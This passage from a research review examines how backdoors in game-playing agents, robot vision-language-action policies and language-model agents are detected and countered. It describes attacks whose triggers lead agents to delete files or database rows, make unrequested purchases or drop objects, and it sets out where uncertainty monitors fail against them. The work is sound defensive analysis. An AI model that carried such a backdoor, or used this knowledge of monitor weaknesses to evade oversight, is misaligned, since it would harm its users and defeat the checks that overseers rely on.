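The effect could equally go the other way. Games tend to begin in similar positions, so PolicyGuard's 20,000 clean episodes should contain many ordinary opening steps. This would make early steps more familiar, lower their variance and cause the published AUROC to understate the detector's ability. But the recurrent network has very little history at the start, and almost all of each pseudo trajectory comes from a recording. It is hard to predict which influence would be stronger.

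To test whether timing explains the AUROC of 0.86, the researchers could run each backdoored agent twice from the same seed, once with the trigger and once without, and compare the variances at the same steps. They could also start attacks at random points throughout the episode. If the AUROC stayed near 0.86 in both tests, timing could not explain it.

### Responding to an alarm

PolicyGuard only detects triggered steps. Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a separate defence or with a simple intervention, such as a safe default action. The right response depends heavily on how harmful a false alarm would be.

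In Breakout, doing nothing for one step is usually harmless, so a defender could replace every flagged action without waiting for more evidence. At the rates for Pong, this would replace one benign action in ten and three malicious actions in four. If errors were independent, the detector would miss seven malicious actions in a row in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks lasting 195 steps. Clustered misses would raise this figure, and a partly blocked attack could still do damage.

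Other tasks have no such harmless action. A simulated humanoid that stops moving its joints may fall over, and a car that brakes on a motorway may cause a crash. A false alarm could also lead to more false alarms, because stopping the agent may leave it in a position it never reached in clean play, which the detector will then treat as suspicious. To avoid this, the defender would need to include interventions in the clean recordings.

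Nasvytis and colleagues give two examples of responses to unfamiliar situations: parking an autonomous car at the side of the road and escalating a security problem in a computer system. Both can give a human time to take over, but a human could not respond within seven Atari steps. For a fast agent, the system would have to enter a safe state automatically before asking for help.

Human attention is also limited. At ten decisions a second, PolicyGuard's single flags would interrupt an operator about once a second even with no attacks. If errors were independent, the cumulative sum described earlier would reduce this to about one false alarm every 13 minutes, and the five-flag rule to one every three hours. Clustered errors would probably make false alarms much more frequent under both rules. An automatic response that causes little disruption can therefore use a sensitive alarm, while handing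 control to a human needs stronger evidence.

### Planning a way around the trigger

The planning defence in *Plan2Cleanse* responds to the opponent's moves, not to an uncertainty alarm. Before deployment, it searches for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent fail, and stores the regions of the action space around them. During play, it checks whether the opponent's latest move falls in one of those regions. If it does, the planner simulates many variations on the agent's own actions over the next few steps and picks the first action with the highest estimated reward.

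In a race between simulated humanoids, this defence raised a backdoored agent's winning rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0 per cent, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any agent, rather than from neutralising the backdoor. In the race between ants, the defended agent won 31.3 per cent, less than the 40.3 per cent it won after retraining with PolicyCleanse. In Pong with a patch trigger, planning raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.95, compared with 1.00 for the undefended agent without the trigger.

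Matching known triggers avoids the many false flags. The defence left the agent's scores in clean games of Pong and Breakout unchanged because it never intervened in them. But it protects only against triggers the search has found. In tests on agents managing a simulated mobile network, the search found a trigger in 73.5 per cent of attempts when the backdoor rarely responded to one, so a well-hidden backdoor could still go undetected.

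An uncertainty alarm could fill this gap by starting the same planning process when something looks wrong, even if the trigger is unknown. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The agent's original action remains among the candidates, so the planner can choose it again after a false alarm. False alarms would then mainly add computation rather than worsen play, provided the simulator is accurate enough for the planner to identify a good action.

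Replanning takes considerable computation. Each replanned action in the humanoid race requires 500 simulations of four steps, or 2,000 simulated steps. With 20 false flags in a clean 200-step episode, the defender would simulate 40,000 steps. The mobile-network agent needs only 50 simulated steps per action. These took an average of 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is within the 10 milliseconds to one second that such a control system allows. A humanoid robot making ten decisions a second would need a simulator that could run 20,000 steps a second from the robot's exact current position.

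## Do the results carry over to robots and language-model agents?

PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard depend on recordings of an agent's normal behaviour in an environment without triggers. Such recordings are easy to make for a game, because a defender can restart it thousands of times under the same rules. Conditions are much more varied for robots and for language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as managing files. In tests on robots, several monitors detected backdoors well on familiar tasks but failed on new ones.

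### What the clean recordings have to cover

PolicyGuard learns from 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. A robot making ten decisions a second would need up to about 111 hours to record them, not counting resets between episodes. A simulator is faster, but its images and physics differ from real ones. Guo and Huang acknowledge that they tested PolicyGuard only in simulation, and that nobody has validated its variance signal under real conditions such as noisy sensors and changing dynamics. They suggest adapting the model from simulation to real environments, but leave this to future work.

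They also call the clean environment a standard assumption of such defences, although SHINE can work without one.

Yu and colleagues assume that a defender can learn an agent's normal behaviour from a limited number of test runs or from logs of past use, and that this behaviour stays stable while the environment remains similar. Logs are easy to collect and match real use closely, but the defender can't be sure they contain no triggers.

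Many harmless changes can make old recordings misleading. A dirty camera lens alters every observation. A new opponent or task creates situations that are not in the recordings, even if the agent handles them well. An updated policy may make different choices in familiar situations.

A modest change in the environment can make an alarm useless by raising its false-positive rate. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 5 per cent of them. If the change raises every benign score by one standard deviation, the alarm flags 26 per cent of them, and if it raises them by two, the alarm flags 64 per cent.

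The defender could raise the threshold to compensate, but this may reduce recall. PolicyGuard's variance has a maximum, so triggered scores that are already close to it have little room to rise when benign scores do. Suppose triggered scores have the same spread as benign ones and a mean 2.5 standard deviations above the original benign mean. If benign scores then rise by one standard deviation and triggered scores don't change, restoring the 5 per cent false-positive rate reduces recall from 80 to 44 per cent.

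### Unfamiliar does not mean malicious

High epistemic uncertainty does not reveal whether an attacker activated a backdoor or the agent met something harmless that the recordings lacked.

If 50 of 1,000 episodes contain a harmless novelty and another contains a trigger, a perfect novelty detector would flag all 51, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. A better uncertainty estimate would not help, because the detector already identifies every unfamiliar episode. Clean recordings of the 50 novelties would help, but the defender would have to anticipate them.

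To tell the two cases apart, the defender needs another kind of evidence, such as how the network arrived at its action or whether the action serves the task the user requested.

### Backdoors in robot policies

Much of the recent work on robot backdoors concerns vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and produce robot movements. Each query to the model usually returns a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. A step here means one query, so a delay of one step can mean several movements.

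*BadVLA* (2025) introduced what it calls the first untargeted backdoor attack on these models. A single visual trigger disrupted the robot's behaviour across several tasks, but the robot performed normally without it. The paper left open whether an attacker could also make the robot do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) presents an attack that aims to do this, using a physical object and a phrase in the instruction to start a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in such models by poisoning only 1 per cent of the training demonstrations.

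### Measuring uncertainty inside the robot's network

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that computes epistemic uncertainty at every query. The detector needs access to the network's internal activations and a small set of clean episodes.

The network divides each camera image into patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers that successive layers update. At each layer, TrustVLA passes the token through the network's output stage, which gives a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. It applies the exponential function to these scores and adds the results to get the total evidence, E. The token's epistemic uncertainty is then

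EU = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of four entries, total evidence of 4 gives an uncertainty of 0.33, and total evidence of 92 gives 0.04. Fu and colleagues treat this number as a useful coordinate for spotting anomalies, not as a calibrated probability. This caution is justified, because the evidence comes from a network that the attacker trained.

TrustVLA examines two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, the second of which survives further training on clean data. In normal operation, uncertainty varied across the image. Under both attacks, it became much more uniform in the late layers and unusually varied in the early ones. TrustVLA combines several of these measurements into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean episodes.

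Part of this score uses low uncertainty as the warning sign, whereas PolicyGuard uses high uncertainty. That part is based on the mean and minimum uncertainty, which measure how low the uncertainty is, not how uniform it is, so a network that is confident about an easy scene could also raise the score.

In simulation, TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 episodes with the BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with the INFUSE trigger. It flagged none of the 2,000 clean episodes run for each attack, which suggests an underlying false-alarm rate below about 0.15 per cent per episode in those conditions.

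After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for a small area of the image where masking returns the score to normal, then paints over it. Under BadVLA, this raised the robot's success rate from zero to between 84.0 and 97.6 per cent, depending on the group of tasks. Fu and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real robot arm, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 attempts per task. With the trigger present, the robot succeeded once in each task without the defence, and 15 and 24 times with it. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded 17 and 28 times.

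Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers in a small part of the image. They do not claim that the defence works under severe changes in conditions.

### Robot monitors on familiar and new tasks

*TMT* (2026) compares a new detector with TrustVLA and nine other methods, including several monitors originally built to detect anomalies or robot failures. It therefore directly tests whether such monitors can detect backdoors.

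One of these monitors, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to imitate the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The imitation is good on inputs like those in the clean recordings and poor on unfamiliar ones, so a large error signals novelty. LogpZO models the observations from successful episodes and looks for departures from them. FIPER normally raises an alarm only if both an RND score and the entropy of the planned actions are high. The researchers used only its RND part, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding action entropy would help detect backdoors.

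The comparison includes the GoBA attack, which uses a physical "toxic box" to redirect the robot towards a goal the attacker chose. The robot may approach, grip and release an object as it does in normal work, so each movement can look harmless.

In one test, the detectors learned from clean episodes of all the tasks in a simulated benchmark. In another, they learned from three tasks and had to detect the attack in seven others. The table gives the results for GoBA. "Detected" is the share of triggered episodes with at least one alarm, and "false alarms" is the corresponding share of benign episodes:

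| Detector | AUROC, familiar tasks | Detected | False alarms | AUROC, new tasks | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 0.996 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 0.983 | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| LogpZO | 0.985 | 99.6% | 11.6% | 0.138 | 0.3% | 41.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 0.979 | 69.0% | 4.4% | 0.626 | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| FIPER (RND part) | 0.976 | 69.6% | 3.8% | 0.297 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| RND | 0.972 | 85.8% | 3.4% | 0.189 | 0.6% | 37.4% |
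| STRIP | 0.949 | 80.4% | 3.0% | 0.940 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| TrustVLA | 0.325 | 18.6% | 22.2% | 0.268 | 18.0% | 50.9% |

On familiar tasks, most of the repurposed monitors were very good at ranking triggered episodes above benign ones. On new tasks, LogpZO and RND did much worse than guessing, because benign episodes usually scored higher than triggered ones. Correct behaviour on a new task may have scored as more unusual than behaviour aimed at the attacker's goal, which the robot pursued in every task. Episode length could also have contributed, since an episode with more queries has more chances to produce one high score.

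STRIP, by contrast, failed because the threshold set on three tasks was much too strict for the other seven. Its AUROC hardly changed, so it still ranked triggered episodes above most benign ones. A defender could probably fix the threshold with a few clean episodes of each new task. Changing the threshold would not fix LogpZO or RND as long as they flag high scores.

TrustVLA did badly against GoBA even on familiar tasks, so the novelty of a task cannot be the main explanation. The attack was also within TrustVLA's intended scope, since Fu and colleagues include physical objects among the triggers it should handle. TrustVLA detected only 10 per cent of attacks on familiar tasks under DropVLA, which uses the word "carefully" and a red dot to make the robot open its gripper. Against BadVLA, however, it detected every attack in both tests, with false alarms in fewer than 1 per cent of benign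 episodes. *TMT* evaluated its own adaptation of TrustVLA, a rival method, so an independent test would be useful. But these results suggest that the uncertainty pattern Fu and colleagues found is a feature of particular attacks, not of backdoors in general.

The direction of the signal also varied between attacks. Against BadVLA on new tasks, the RND part of FIPER had an AUROC of 0.000, so every triggered episode scored lower than every benign one. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong direction for an alarm that goes off at high scores.

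### The best detector may need to catch one attack first

The TMT detector contains two networks, both trained on clean episodes. The first reconstructs the tokens that enter the robot's policy network, taking the previous query into account. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. The second predicts how the tokens change between neighbouring layers, so it monitors how the policy processes an input as well as what the input contains.

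This second network was much better on new tasks. Under DropVLA, it detected 73.6 per cent of attacks by itself, compared with 15.2 per cent for the first. This may be because the way a policy processes images changes less between tasks than the images do.

However, the detector monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, which it chooses after an attack. The first network must first flag a suspicious episode on a familiar task. The system then uses the scores to confirm the attack, without anyone having to label the episode as malicious, and picks the layers where processing deviated most. The 73.6 per cent figure therefore applies to a defender who has already caught an attack. Before that, the defender might have only the first network, with its figure of 15.2 per cent.

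The first network's threshold comes from the highest score in each clean episode, plus a safety margin. This directly controls false alarms per episode, even if high scores cluster. It still depends on future episodes resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Under GoBA, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.6 per cent on familiar tasks to 8.6 per cent on new ones.

Detection delay matters as much for robots as for game-playing agents. The researchers' example is a robot that drops a knife when a backdoor opens its gripper. Under DropVLA on familiar tasks, FIPER's RND part detected every attack but took 36 queries on average. The TMT detector took 2.4 on familiar tasks and 5.7 on new ones. Even TMT's shorter delay could be too long to stop the knife from falling.

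The detection rates also count some alarms raised before the trigger appeared. For TrustVLA against DropVLA on new tasks, the researchers report a detection rate of 0.4 per cent but no alarms at or after the trigger's appearance. The few detections must therefore have been false alarms in episodes that later contained an attack.

The researchers also tested GoBA on a real robot arm with four pick-and-place tasks, two for fitting the detectors and two for testing. The TMT detector and RND detected every attack without a false alarm. RND had failed in simulation, so the physical test tasks probably resembled the fitting tasks more closely than they did in simulation. The reported percentages suggest 60 benign episodes, and zero false alarms in 60 episodes is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. The researchers left out STRIP because evaluating several altered images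 per query took too long for the robot's control loop.

### A step in a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually works in repeated steps, each made up of reasoning, an action and its result. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find every occurrence of "error" in a file. In one step, the agent writes the thought "I need to find the file", runs a command that lists a folder's contents, and reads the result. The action could also be a database query or a click in an online shop.

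The model produces both the thought and the action as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A defender who can see these probabilities can compute their entropy, but this entropy is not the same as the agent's uncertainty about what to do.

Token entropy can be high when the action is certain. If an agent is equally likely to use any of four wordings for the same harmless command, the choice of wording has an entropy of 1.39 nats. Token entropy can also be low when the action is uncertain. If one token in a 20-token command determines whether the agent copies or deletes a folder, with equal probability, and the other 19 tokens are certain, the average entropy is only 0.035 nats per token.

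The thought adds a further complication. The uncertainty of a whole step is

H(thought, action) = H(thought) + H(action | thought)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the agent has written its thought. An agent might be equally likely to decide to list the files or to delete them. Ignoring differences in wording, the thought then has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Once the agent has written "I need to delete the files", the command follows almost automatically, and its entropy is close to zero. A monitor that examined only the command would not notice that the agent could easily have done something else.

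A defender could measure uncertainty about the action itself by running the model several times on the same history, without executing the proposed actions, and grouping those actions by their effects. If nine out of ten runs proposed listing the files and one proposed deleting them, the entropy over effects would be about 0.33 nats. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and the defender also needs a way to judge which commands have the same effect.

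### When the samples agree on the malicious action

Li and colleagues tested a related method, SelfCheckGPT, which generates several responses and checks whether they are consistent. Its developers designed it to find unreliable statements, assuming that a model's invented facts tend to vary between responses. A backdoored agent's malicious actions need not vary in this way. Li and colleagues poisoned half of the training data, so an agent could learn the malicious action thoroughly and repeat it in every response.

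The results fit this explanation. In the main tests, which covered three language models, three kinds of task and two kinds of attack, between 52 and 94 per cent of attacks got past the method, and it flagged between 7 and 32 per cent of benign cases. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the share of attacks it stopped was smaller than the share of benign cases it flagged. It did much better in an extra test with GPT-4o, a more capable model, where 23 per cent of attacks got past it and it flagged 7 per cent of benign cases.

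An alarm for unusually consistent or confident output might therefore work better against some of these backdoors. As with policy entropy, the defender would have to know how confident the agent normally is in similar situations.

None of these studies tests step-by-step uncertainty as a signal of triggered actions in a backdoored language-model agent, whether computed from token probabilities or from a separate model of clean behaviour. The agreement test comes closest. PolicyGuard's results in games are therefore not evidence that a similar detector would work on these agents.

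Li and colleagues also examined whether a language model could be used to identify the trigger itself as unusual. A defence called ONION uses a separate model to find and remove words that make a sentence less fluent. The meaningless trigger "cf" from earlier research ranked first in the list of suspicious words. The triggers used against the agents were ordinary text, such as "update", and ranked about 21 places lower on average. Such triggers are hard to recognise as unusual, like the missing brick in Breakout.

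### Comparing the agent's actions with its reasons

Li and colleagues' own defence, ReAgent, does not measure uncertainty. It looks for contradictions between what the user asked for, what the agent wrote in its thoughts and what it did:

1. At each step, a language model judges whether the action matches the thought. If the thought is about finding a file but the command deletes files, ReAgent raises an alarm.
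2. When the task is complete, the model reads all the thoughts and tries to reconstruct the user's instruction from them. If the reconstruction differs from the real instruction, for example by including a deletion that the user never requested, ReAgent raises an alarm.

The first check suits backdoors that change only the agent's action, and the second suits those that also change its thoughts, because a malicious plan then appears in the reconstructed instruction. The suspect agent's own language model makes the judgements, so ReAgent needs no threshold or separate clean model. The method assumes that the backdoor does not impair the model's judgement, even though the instruction it reads contains the trigger.

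The main tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, all from 2024 or earlier. The ranges below cover the three models and both kinds of attack:

| Task | Trigger | Malicious action | Attacks that got past ReAgent | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files | ".txt" | Delete text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Managing a database | "update" | Delete rows | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | "sneaker" | Buy Adidas sneakers | 10–48% | 12–24% |

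In the extra test with GPT-4o, which covered only file management, ReAgent missed 12 per cent of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 6 per cent. In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgement reduced the false-positive rate from 38 to 6 per cent and the share of missed attacks from 14 to 10 per cent.

These rates overstate how much damage ReAgent would prevent. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if it evades detection, but the second check runs only after the task is complete. By then, a database agent may already have deleted rows. The first check could prevent this if it ran before each command took effect. For attacks that also change the thoughts, however, the second check made most of the detections.

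ReAgent has an advantage over a novelty detector because it checks the agent's thoughts and actions against the user's instruction. If they fit, a task should not raise an alarm merely because it is new. The same check might help against attacks such as GoBA, where the robot's movements look normal but serve the wrong goal. For robot policies that produce movements without written reasoning, the detector would need another way to infer the goal.

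The comparison is limited by how well the model interprets the text. Some false alarms arose because the reconstructed instruction contained "within my price range" where the user had written "below $40.00". The model also sometimes treated "need to purchase" and "looking for" as different requests.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness: if a user asks for sneakers and the agent buys Adidas sneakers, the purchase satisfies the instruction, even if a clean agent would have compared all the brands. Recordings of clean behaviour could help. If a clean agent chose Adidas 20 per cent of the time and a triggered one always did, a single Adidas purchase would be only five times as likely from the triggered agent as from the clean one. Three independent Adidas purchases in a row would be 125 times as likely, but a monitor would have to compare separate shopping tasks to notice them.
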